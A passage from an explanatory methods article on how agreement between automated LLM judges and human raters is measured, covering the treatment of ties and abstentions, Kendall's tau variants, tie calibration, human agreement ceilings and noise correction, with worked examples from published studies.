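| Count everything | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Half credit for one-sided ties | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Kappa on three labels | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0 |

"Agreement without ties" can therefore mean two things, and they rank the judges in opposite orders. If only human ties are excluded, the tie-calling judge gets no credit for the 16 comparisons it called ties. If its own ties are excluded too, its tie calls help determine which comparisons it is scored on. Giving half credit for ties is too generous to a judge that calls every comparison a tie. Publishing the full table of counts avoids the problem here too.

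### MT-Bench with and without ties

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known claim that an automated judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The language model GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. If its two verdicts conflicted, the result counted as a tie.

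The abstract reports "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". That figure excludes every comparison that either rater called a tie. The study also reports agreement with ties included.

| | Counting ties | Dropping ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% | 82% |
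| Claude-v1 and a person, first turn | 54% | 85% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 did about as well as a second person whether ties were counted or dropped, though people were a point ahead on the follow-up questions when ties counted. This comparison depends less on how ties are treated than the 80% figure, which relies entirely on dropping them. The comparison between judges changes even more, with Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, equal to GPT-4 when ties are dropped but 12 points behind when they count.

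Claude-v1 benefited from having fewer comparisons scored. Dropping ties kept 859 of GPT-4's 1,343 votes but only 648 of Claude-v1's 1,341. Many of Claude-v1's ties were probably cases where it gave different verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 24% of the time, against 65% for GPT-4. If researchers record these conflicts as ties, dropping ties removes them from the judge's score.

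The vote counts also give a rough estimate of how often the raters agreed about ties. GPT-4 and people gave the same verdict, counting ties, in about 886 of 1,343 comparisons (66%). They named the same winner in about 730 of the 859 where both chose one (85%), so both called a tie in about 156. At least one of them called a tie in 484 comparisons, and they agreed on only about a third of these. For two people, the share was 27%. Both pairs of raters usually agreed on the winner when each rater chose one, but they often disagreed about whether there was a difference. The voting page asked people to use the tie button sparingly, which may have contributed to this disagreement.

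On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, the same study found that every judge agreed with the visitors' votes 83% to 87% of the time when ties were excluded, and 53% to 64% when they were counted. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25% of the single-turn comparisons. It reversed the human preference 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that scores answers by the individual facts they contain. The paper attributes GPT-4.1's extra reversals to its rarely calling ties, and the paper's counts support this. GPT-4.1 also named the same winner as people more often, 2,298 times against 1,862. When the person and the method both named a winner, the agreement rates were similar, at 68% for GPT-4.1 and 70% for the fact-based method.

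### A gap that chance correction doesn't explain

Mixing the two rules can make a judge's agreement with people look mostly due to chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges matched people on 79% to 85% of comparisons after the researchers dropped human ties, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance correction. The gap averages 39 percentage points. They argue that when chance agreement is near one third, agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

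But the formula gives a much higher value:

(0.85 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.775

One third is also the wrong value for chance agreement once the ties are removed. Two equally common labels remain, so expected agreement is about one half and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require expected agreement of 0.71. With two labels, both raters would have to favor the same answer position about 82% of the time, but the paper describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

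A more likely explanation is that the paper dropped ties from one figure and kept them in the other. This is an inference from the paper's definitions, which exclude human ties from the agreement figure but state no such restriction for kappa. Suppose people call a tie in a fifth of comparisons, about the rate implied by the vote counts of Zheng and colleagues. A judge that never ties and agrees with people on 85% of the other comparisons agrees with them on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% overall. Agreement expected by chance is 0.40, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.47, close to the paper's figure. Without ties, the same judge's kappa would be 0.70. Chance correction therefore accounts for 15 of the 38 points between 0.85 and 0.47, and ties account for the other 23.

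The other two benchmarks support this explanation because their reference labels contain no ties. RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. When the two labels are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement minus 1, so the gap between agreement and kappa should be 1 minus the agreement.

| Benchmark | Mean agreement | Gap expected from chance correction | Mean gap reported |
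|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.91 | 9 points | 10 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.79 | 21 points | 24 points |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 17 points | 39 points |

Chance correction predicts the gap to within 3 points on the benchmarks without ties, but it is off by 22 points on MT-Bench, which includes ties. The gap is wider on JudgeBench than on RewardBench because the judges made more mistakes on JudgeBench.

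A dominant label raises chance agreement, as in the skewed samples above. Norman and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that balanced labels raise it. With three labels, chance agreement is 33% if both raters use each label equally often and 66% if both use them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Having fewer labels also raises chance agreement, so MT-Bench, with three balanced labels, should lose less to chance correction than a two-label benchmark with the same raw agreement between judges and people.

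A kappa near 0.48 indicates that these judges reproduce human verdicts only moderately well when "no difference" is one of the options. The judges are fairly good at picking the winner, but a reader who attributes this kappa to chance may conclude that the 85% agreement is largely luck. Changing the prompt might also make a judge call ties more as people do, whereas no prompt would help if chance were the cause.

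The differences between benchmarks are more robust because they don't depend on this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth of 21 on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas span 0.13 on MT-Bench, where people recorded their preferences, but 0.60 on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct. Someone who chose a judge by its rank on MT-Bench would learn little about how well it recognizes correct answers. The paper also finds that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly while favoring one answer position. It recommends kappa as the headline figure, which is reasonable if researchers calculate kappa and raw agreement on the same comparisons.

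### Ties between graded scores

A judge that gives scores produces a tie whenever two answers receive the same score. Researchers have studied such ties closely in machine translation, where the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automated evaluators, called automatic metrics, with human scores. WMT's human raters now often mark the errors in each translation, so all flawless translations get the same top score. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, found that human scores tied on between 15% and 53% of pairs, depending on the test set.

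Kendall's tau measures how often two raters order pairs in the same way. Let C be the number of pairs that people and the judge order alike and D the number they order oppositely. H is the number that only people tie, J the number that only the judge ties, and T the number that both tie. The most common version is

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + H) × (C + D + J)]

T doesn't appear in this formula, so the judge earns no credit for recognizing that two translations are equally good. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares several versions of tau that handle ties differently. If the verdicts of the decisive judge and the tie-calling judge had come from scores, these versions would give the following results.

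| Version | Formula | Decisive judge | Tie-calling judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / all pairs | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Tau-b | as above | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Ignore all ties | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Ignore human ties, treat the judge's as errors | (C − D − J) / (C + D + J) | 0.71 | 0.43 |

"Kendall's tau" therefore doesn't determine which judge is better unless the version is specified. Some versions are also easy to game. If all ties are dropped, a judge can tie every pair of translations except an obvious one, rank that pair correctly, and get a perfect tau of 1, with C = 1 and D = 0.

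Tau-b has a similar weakness when researchers calculate it for each source sentence and average the results. If a judge gives all translations of a sentence the same score, tau-b becomes zero divided by zero, and the sentence drops out of the average. A judge that orders the translations of 2 easy sentences perfectly and ties all the translations of 8 hard ones therefore averages 1. Deutsch and colleagues point out that a metric could raise its average by producing ties where it would probably do badly. Counting undefined results as zero would remove that advantage.

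They propose a simpler measure that rewards correct ties:

pairwise accuracy = (C + T) / (C + D + H + J + T)

This is raw agreement on three labels with every pair counted, so it is 0.60 for the decisive judge and 0.70 for the tie-calling one. Many metrics give scores with several decimals, so they almost never produce an exact tie. The proposal therefore includes tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold. For each metric, an algorithm picks the threshold that gives the highest pairwise accuracy. Here is an example with five pairs of translations.

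| Pair | People's verdict | Judge's score for A minus its score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A better | +0.30 |
| 2 | Tie | +0.04 |
| 3 | B better | −0.15 |
| 4 | Tie | −0.08 |
| 5 | A better | +0.06 |

With a threshold of zero, the judge gets pairs 1, 3 and 5 right, for an accuracy of 0.60. A threshold of 0.04 turns pair 2 into a correct tie and raises accuracy to 0.80. At 0.08, the judge also gets pair 4 right but now gets pair 5 wrong, so accuracy stays at 0.80. At 0.30, it calls every pair a tie and gets only the two human ties right, for an accuracy of 0.40.

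### Objections to tie calibration

Calibrated accuracy has a floor. A large enough threshold ties every pair, so a metric calibrated on the test set can never score below the share of human ties. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) lists results for English-to-German translation at WMT 2024. A dummy metric that was given only the source text, and so scored all translations of a sentence alike, reached 0.429. BLEU, an old measure based on overlapping words, barely exceeded it at 0.431, and the best metric reached 0.542. An accuracy of 0.43 on this test set is therefore no evidence that a metric can tell better translations from worse ones.

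Perrella and colleagues show that calibration also favors metrics with finely graded scores. They added random noise to the scores of two metrics that can take only a limited set of values. The noise was small enough that it broke ties at random without reversing any ordering. A fair procedure should rank the noisy versions no higher than the originals, but on samples with few human ties, the noisy versions did significantly better. On a sample with no human ties, the noisy version of GEMBA-MQM, a judge built on GPT-4, would rank second and the original second to last. This is because a calibration threshold near zero could leave the noisy version with no ties, but no threshold could remove the ties already present in the original's scores.

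Calibrating on separate data doesn't fully solve this. When Perrella and colleagues set the thresholds on a held-out fifth of the data and varied the share of human ties in it, the ranking of metrics changed. Finely graded metrics fell in the ranking when that share differed much from the share in the test data. Perrella and colleagues still prefer held-out data, and the case for it is stronger in certification than in a competition. A judge in use has no human labels for choosing its threshold, so a figure obtained by choosing the threshold on the test labels overstates what the judge will achieve.

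Dilanni and Deutsch criticize pairwise accuracy for ignoring the size of differences. Under the WMT scoring scheme, a translation loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, but pairwise accuracy gives a pair that differs by one minor error the same weight as a pair that differs by several major ones. In the 2024 results, pairwise accuracy ranked a metric sixth of 26 even though it used only the translation and so couldn't check it against the source. Their alternative takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores for every two translations of a sentence, then calculates one Pearson correlation over all these pairs. It needs no threshold, because it treats a near-tie as a small difference, and it ranks the same metric sixteenth. However, a single extreme score can strongly affect the result.

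The choice between these statistics can decide whether a metric appears better than people. In the 2023 English-to-German data, people had scored the translations three times, and Dilanni and Deutsch treated two of those rounds as metrics predicting the third. The two rounds came fifth and eighth under pairwise accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, but first and second under the correlation of differences. Dilanni and Deutsch count this in favor of their statistic because they assume people are the better raters. That may be right, but if a statistic is chosen because it ranks people first, its ranking isn't evidence that they are better. WMT continued to use calibrated pairwise accuracy for individual translations in 2024 and 2025.

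### "Cannot assess"

A tie is a verdict about two answers, while an abstention withholds a verdict, perhaps because the judge lacks a document it needs. As with ties, researchers need to choose deliberately how to handle abstentions. Suppose a person and a judge decide whether 100 answers meet a criterion, and each may say "cannot assess".

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
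|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 40 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Person: unmet | 4 | 21 | 5 | 30 |
| Person: cannot assess | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

There are three common ways to calculate agreement from this table, and they give quite different results.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the item if either rater abstains | 69 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
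| Recode it as "unmet" | 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Excluding abstentions limits the statistic to answers on which both raters gave a verdict. It does not measure agreement on the other 31 answers, so researchers should report the number excluded alongside the result.

After "cannot assess" is recoded as "unmet", agreement measures whether the judge and the person would pass the same answers. This makes sense if both labels lead to the same action, as when a publisher releases only answers that demonstrably meet the criterion. But recoding also counts some different labels as agreement. Of the 40 answers that both now label "unmet", 19 had at least one "cannot assess". For an overseer, recoding an abstention as "no misconduct found" could be dangerous, because a missing activity log would look like a clean record. If a person must investigate whenever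 the overseer can't decide, recoding the abstention as a flag is better.

Including "cannot assess" as a third label shows whether the judge and the person abstain on the same answers. Agreement on that label alone, calculated as for "unmet" in the previous section, is 2 × 9 / (20 + 20) = 0.45. The two raters often disagree about which answers they can assess, though they mostly agree on the answers they both assess. Three-label kappa combines these results in one number, and it gives a disagreement between "met" and "cannot assess" the same weight as one between "met" and "unmet".

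Excluding abstentions can also make a judge look better just because it abstains more. Suppose a judge is right on 57 of 60 easy answers and 24 of 40 hard ones, so its accuracy is 0.81. If it abstains on all the hard ones, its accuracy on the rest is 0.95. That may be acceptable if people review the other 40, but the 0.95 certifies the judge only for the easy answers. Counting every abstention as wrong and then as right shows how much the exclusion matters, because it gives the range of possible accuracy on all 100 answers, here 0.57 to 0.97.

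Outputs that contain no readable verdict need separate treatment. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as a judge without further training, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs were unusable, depending on the prompt. Dropping these outputs would hide how often the judge fails to give a verdict. If the judge will run unattended, each unusable output should count as a failure. But if the software repeats the request until it gets a verdict, the test should do the same.

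People also abstain, and a study's results don't always show it. Raters in the MT-Bench study could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, so the human votes probably underrepresent comparisons that people found hard. Comparing the judge with people is fair only if both rate the same items under the same rule. If the judge may skip hard items, human-human agreement should be measured on the items it kept, where people are likely to agree more too.

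## How high can agreement go when people disagree with each other?

If people disagree because they make mistakes, a judge that makes fewer mistakes will agree with a person more often than a second person does. Human-human agreement is therefore not always an upper limit on a judge's agreement with people, though researchers often treat it as one. For example, *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared an automated classifier with human annotators in 13 languages, and its main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on the classifier's performance.

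### Two people who are each right 90% of the time

Suppose an answer either meets a criterion or doesn't, people label 90% of answers correctly, and one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A perfect judge agrees with a person whenever that person is right, which is 90% of the time. This is 8 points higher than the agreement between two people, but the judge still appears to be wrong on a tenth of the answers.

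More generally, a judge that is right with probability j and a person who is right with probability q agree on this share of answers:

jq + (1 − j)(1 − q)

Under these assumptions, if people do better than guessing, a judge agrees with individuals more often than they agree with one another only if it is more accurate than they are (j > q).

Kappa has a similar ceiling. If both labels are equally common, kappa is 0.64 between the two people and 0.80 between the perfect judge and one person. The second value is the square root of the first at any level of human accuracy, so a judge could reach 0.60 when the human-human kappa is 0.36.

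In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the judge agreed with individual annotators on 82.6% of verdicts, while annotators agreed with each other on 79.3%. If mistakes were independent, the formula would imply that the annotators were right about 88% of the time and the judge about 93%. But the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before giving their own labels, which may have drawn them towards its verdicts. In that case, the extra agreement doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than the annotators.

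### Comparing a judge with the majority

A more common problem is that researchers compare the judge with a panel's majority vote, then compare that result with the agreement between pairs of people. The majority is an easier target because it makes fewer mistakes than its members do. With three people who are each right 90% of the time, all three are right on 72.9% of answers and exactly two are right on another 24.3%, so the majority is right on 97.2%. A judge that is right 86% of the time agrees with this majority on

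0.86 × 0.972 + 0.14 × 0.028 = 0.84

of answers. The judge is less accurate than every person on the panel, but its 84% looks better than the human-human figure of 82%.

| | Agreement with one person | Agreement with the majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that is right 86% of the time | 79% | 84% |
| Another person, right 90% of the time | 82% | 88% |
| Perfect judge | 90% | 97% |

The judge and the person are in the right order within each column. The error comes from comparing the judge's figure in one column with the person's figure in the other.

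This comparison becomes more lenient as people become less accurate. If each person is right only 80% of the time, two people agree on 68% of answers. A judge needs 73% accuracy to agree that often with the majority of three people, and 70% accuracy to do so with the majority of five.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) makes this comparison in a study where people and a judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, which the paper describes as well above the pairwise human figure of 56%. The conclusion may still be right in this case. On average, the majority made up 65% of the votes, so a typical participant voted with it about 65% of the time. The judge agreed with the majority more often than that, even though participants' own votes helped decide the majority and the judge's did not.

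*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the benchmark described earlier, also made this comparison. For validity, one of its three qualities, it reports a kappa of 0.82 for the judge and 0.82 to 0.91 for pairs of experts. The judge only matched the pair that agreed least, and it might have scored below that pair if it had been compared with one expert at a time.

A fair comparison scores the judge and a person against the same labels. Calderon and colleagues leave out one person at a time, then score both that person and the judge against the remaining people. In the example above, the judge would match the remaining two people 79% of the time on average and the left-out person would match them 82% of the time, so the judge would correctly score lower.

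*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on three software datasets, in which people had rated code summaries, code readability, and the messages programmers write to explain a change. It compared the judge with the panel's median rating, and each person with the median of the others. This gave the judge a slight advantage, because its target included one more rater. On all three datasets, the judge that the original study had reported as its best still fell below the human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

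### Ceilings for graded scores

For graded scores, the usual model treats each rating as a true score plus a random error. A single rater's reliability, R₁, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the true scores. If people's errors are independent and equally large, R₁ is also the correlation between two people's ratings. Averaging the ratings of k people leaves the true variance as it was and divides the error variance by k. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a panel's mean:

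R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

A perfect judge, whose scores equal the true scores, has a correlation of √R_k with the panel mean. Narayanan estimated R₁ at 0.45 for three experts who rated the relevance of news summaries in the SummEval dataset. The reliability of their mean is (3 × 0.45) / (1 + 2 × 0.45) = 0.71, so the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that mean is √0.71 = 0.84.

| People in the panel | Reliability of the mean | Perfect judge's correlation with the mean | Another person's correlation with the mean |
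|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The unfair comparison is just as easy to make here. When the correlation between two people is 0.45, another person would have a correlation of 0.57 with the mean of three people. A judge that has a correlation of 0.50 with that mean therefore agrees with it less than another person would, even though 0.50 is higher than 0.45.

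Spearman–Brown assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that people's ratings are equally noisy on every item. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling that needs neither assumption:

ceiling = √[(variance of the item means − average noise in those means) / variance of the item means]

The noise in an item's mean is the variance of its ratings divided by the number of ratings. Here is an example with four items.

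| Item | Ratings | Mean | Variance of the ratings | Noise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of the four means is 1.67 and the average noise is 0.25, so the ceiling is √((1.67 − 0.25) / 1.67) = 0.92. Four items are far too few in practice; Cumlin recommends at least 50, with three or more ratings each.

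The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between the mean ratings of two similar panels. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into two halves. The predicted and actual correlations matched for one set of speech clips (0.80), for films (0.73) and for music (0.50). For a second set of speech clips, with much noisier ratings, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual one was 0.30.

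A ceiling helps show how much of a low correlation comes from noisy ratings rather than a weak evaluator. Cumlin examined DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 while the ceiling fell only to 0.70, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the poor result.

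*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) independently derives the same kind of ceiling, along with a lower limit on a judge's errors. The expected squared difference between a judge's scores and the panel means can't be lower than the average variance of people's ratings of an item, divided by the number of ratings per item. If that variance is 0.8 and each item has five ratings, the limit is 0.16, so even a perfect judge would typically differ from the panel mean by about 0.4 points. Unlike a correlation, the squared difference also increases when a judge scores every item too high.

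### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise in the ratings lowers a correlation, and statisticians call this attenuation. If they know how reliable the two sets of scores are, they can estimate the correlation without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(panel's reliability × judge's reliability)

In Narayanan's study, the largest judge's relevance scores correlated at 0.59 with the three experts' mean scores. Correcting only for the panel's noise gives an estimated correlation of 0.59 / 0.84 = 0.70 with the experts' true scores.

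Correcting for the judge's own noise as well gives an estimate of how well the judge would do if we averaged its scores over many runs. If the judge's reliability were 0.80, the estimate would rise from 0.70 to 0.79. That figure would be misleading for a judge that scores each answer once. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models three times each with identical settings, and the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of MT-Bench comparisons.

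The correction assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the true scores, to one another and to the judge's errors. When an assumption fails, or the sample is small, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.88 with a ceiling of 0.84 gives 1.05.

Sampling error can produce a corrected correlation above one, since the uncorrected correlation and the reliability are both estimates. Another cause is a measure of reliability that is too strict for the purpose. Krippendorff's alpha counts it as disagreement if one person scores every item a point lower than the others, but this doesn't affect the judge's correlation with the panel mean, so dividing by the square root of alpha overcorrects. The developers may also have tuned the judge's prompt on the same ratings, so that it reproduces some of these raters'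 errors. Reporting a value above one as "1.00" would conceal all of these problems. It's better to publish the uncorrected correlation and the reliability estimate, with a confidence interval for the corrected figure.

### A person compared with their own panel

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on the 20 datasets of JUDGE-BENCH. To estimate a ceiling on agreement for datasets with several ratings per item, they simulated a single rater by picking one human rating for each item at random. They then calculated this rater's kappa or Spearman correlation with the panel's combined ratings, repeated the process 1,000 times and called the average an upper bound.

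Most of the models' scores were well below these bounds. GPT-4o came close when judging the factual consistency of summaries, with a kappa of 0.72 against a bound of 0.74. Its correlation of 0.78 on the quality of recipes exceeded the bound of 0.65. Bavaresco and her co-authors warn that this can happen because the bounds are estimates. It could also happen with unlimited data, because the bound describes how well one person does, and a perfect judge would do better. In the example with people who are right 90% of the time, a panel member agrees with the majority of three on 91% of answers, while a perfect judge agrees with it on 97%.

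The bound can also be too high, because the combined ratings include the simulated rater's own. This matters most when people hardly agree. If three people gave scores at random, each person's scores would still have a correlation of 1/√3 = 0.58 with the mean of the three. On Topical Chat, a set of dialogue responses with three raters, their alpha was 0.08 and the bound for graded scores was 0.56, about what random ratings would produce. With 0.08 as a rough estimate of R₁, the Spearman–Brown ceiling is 0.45. In this model, with three raters, the bound is above the true ceiling when R₁ is less than 0.25 and below it when R₁ is higher.

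### Splitting items by how far people agree

An overall agreement figure combines items on which everyone agrees with items that divide people. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports them separately. One of its datasets, MNLI, contains about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers compared the human majority with the most frequent answer that the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, gave over 20 runs.

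| Sentence pairs | Share of the dataset | Alpha among people | Alpha, judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems to match people overall, but it falls well short of them when they are unanimous and seems to do much better when they are divided. Elangovan and her co-authors conclude that the overall match is largely an illusion caused by noisy labels.

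Pooling contributes to this illusion, because every disagreement among people lowers their alpha, while the judge only has to match one combined label. In the same study, individual people's labels matched the majority 88% of the time, and the judge's matched it 82% of the time. This comparison favors people, since each person's vote counts towards the majority. The shares in the table imply that people would score about 84% if each were compared with the other four instead. The judge was therefore slightly worse than a person on the fairest of these comparisons.

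But splitting the items is also misleading. People agree perfectly on the unanimous items only because we selected those items for agreement. The table below applies the split to the imaginary panel of three people who are each right 90% of the time.

| | Unanimous answers (73%) | Answers that split the panel 2–1 (27%) | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between panel members | 100% | 33% | 82% |
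| Fourth person and the majority | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Judge that is right 86% of the time and the majority | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Coin toss and the majority | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fourth person is exactly as accurate as the panel members, but seems worse than them on the unanimous answers and far better on the divided ones. The pattern that Elangovan and her co-authors found would therefore appear even if the judge were as good as a person. Tossing a coin also beats the panel on the divided answers, and Elangovan and her co-authors found the same with a simulated judge that labels at random.

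He and colleagues tested for this effect by putting a person in the judge's place. They held one person out, sorted the items by how much the others agreed, and compared the held-out person with the others. On the code summaries that people disagreed on, the held-out person had the same kind of apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo's lead on those summaries is therefore not evidence that it judged their content better than people did. With six or more raters, a cleaner design is to use half of the panel to sort the items and the other half to compare the judge with people.

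*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, a follow-up by Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), included human experts who played no part in the sorting. Five radiologists had labeled 500 chest X-rays, and the researchers compared three other radiologists and several AI models with the majority labels from those five. One label was whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

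| Panel's labels for support devices | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| Four agree | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Three agree | 50 | 67% | 62% |

The comparison here is fair in every row. The model was wrong about more than a quarter of the X-rays that the panel found clear, a serious weakness that disagreement among people can't explain. The contested X-rays would have hidden this weakness, because even radiologists were not far above chance on those.

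Scores from small groups need caution. For enlarged hearts, the overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, the scores were 0.70 and 0.35, but only about 6 of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

A judge's agreement with people on unanimous items can also depend on the scale the judge uses. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, a judge's agreement with people was 0.93 with binary verdicts and 0.63 with graded ones.

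### When the assumptions fail

The ceilings for binary labels assume that every item is equally difficult, but the X-rays varied in difficulty. For support devices, the other radiologists matched the panel's majority on 93% of X-rays. If all the X-rays had been equally difficult, they would have matched it on about 87% of those that split the panel three to two, but they actually matched it on only 67%.

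Unequal difficulty can change the ceiling a great deal. Suppose people always label 80% of answers correctly and can only guess on the other 20%. They are right 90% of the time, but two people now agree on 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 90% of answers, instead of the 82% expected if all answers were equally hard. A perfect judge also agrees with one person on 90%, so it can't exceed human-human agreement. It does no better against the majority of three people, because the majority of three guesses is right only half the time. Human-human agreement therefore doesn't determine the ceiling unless we also know how people's mistakes are spread across the answers.

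Errors that people share are harder to detect because they make the ratings look more reliable. Suppose 45% of the variance in a person's ratings reflects the quality of the answers, 20% reflects a shared preference for long answers, and 35% is individual error. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.65, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.92 for the mean of three. A judge with the same preference for long answers can reach this ceiling, but one that measures quality perfectly and ignores length reaches only 0.77.

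People's errors can also become related during rating. The SummEval experts rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see their colleagues' earlier scores. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some may have corrected real mistakes and others may have conformed, but Spearman–Brown treats both as reduced noise. Reliability also can't show whether a panel measures the right thing. Narayanan found that the average ratings of SummEval's experts and of its crowdworkers were both reliable but almost unrelated.

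Finally, people may disagree because some items have more than one defensible answer. Suppose 60% of careful readers would call a certain text hostile and 40% would not. Two readers agree about such a text 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A judge that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a reader 60% of the time, which is the most any judge can achieve. This is higher than human-human agreement only because the judge always gives the majority answer and readers sometimes don't. Applying the formula for independent mistakes would lead to the wrong conclusion that the judge is more accurate than a typical reader.

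In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that much of the disagreement in text classification is of this kind. They repeated tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders. The models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on texts that also divided the human coders. This alone doesn't settle the matter, because the same text could mislead both people and models. Their stronger evidence is that clarifying a vague set of coding instructions raised agreement among people and also between people and the more capable models. At least part of the ceiling on agreement therefore came from the instructions.

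## How much of the disagreement comes from the judge, the prompt, the item or the people?

Vague instructions are only one source of disagreement between a judge and a person. The judge's scores also depend on the wording of its prompt and may change with a different model or another run, and people differ among themselves. An agreement coefficient mixes all of these sources. Generalizability theory estimates how much each one contributes, which helps researchers decide whether to add prompts, models or people. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and recent work on automated judges mostly follows Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

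### Objects, facets and variance components

The object of measurement is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as answers, students or AI systems. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the prompt or the run. Researchers treat a facet as random if their conclusions should also hold for raters or prompts they didn't use, and as fixed if they care only about the ones they used. A generalizability study, or G-study, varies the facets and estimates how much of the variation in scores is due to each one. These amounts are called variance components. A decision study, or D-study, uses them to predict how reliable the scores would be under another design, for example with more raters.

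Suppose two judges score four answers.

| Answer | Judge X | Judge Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

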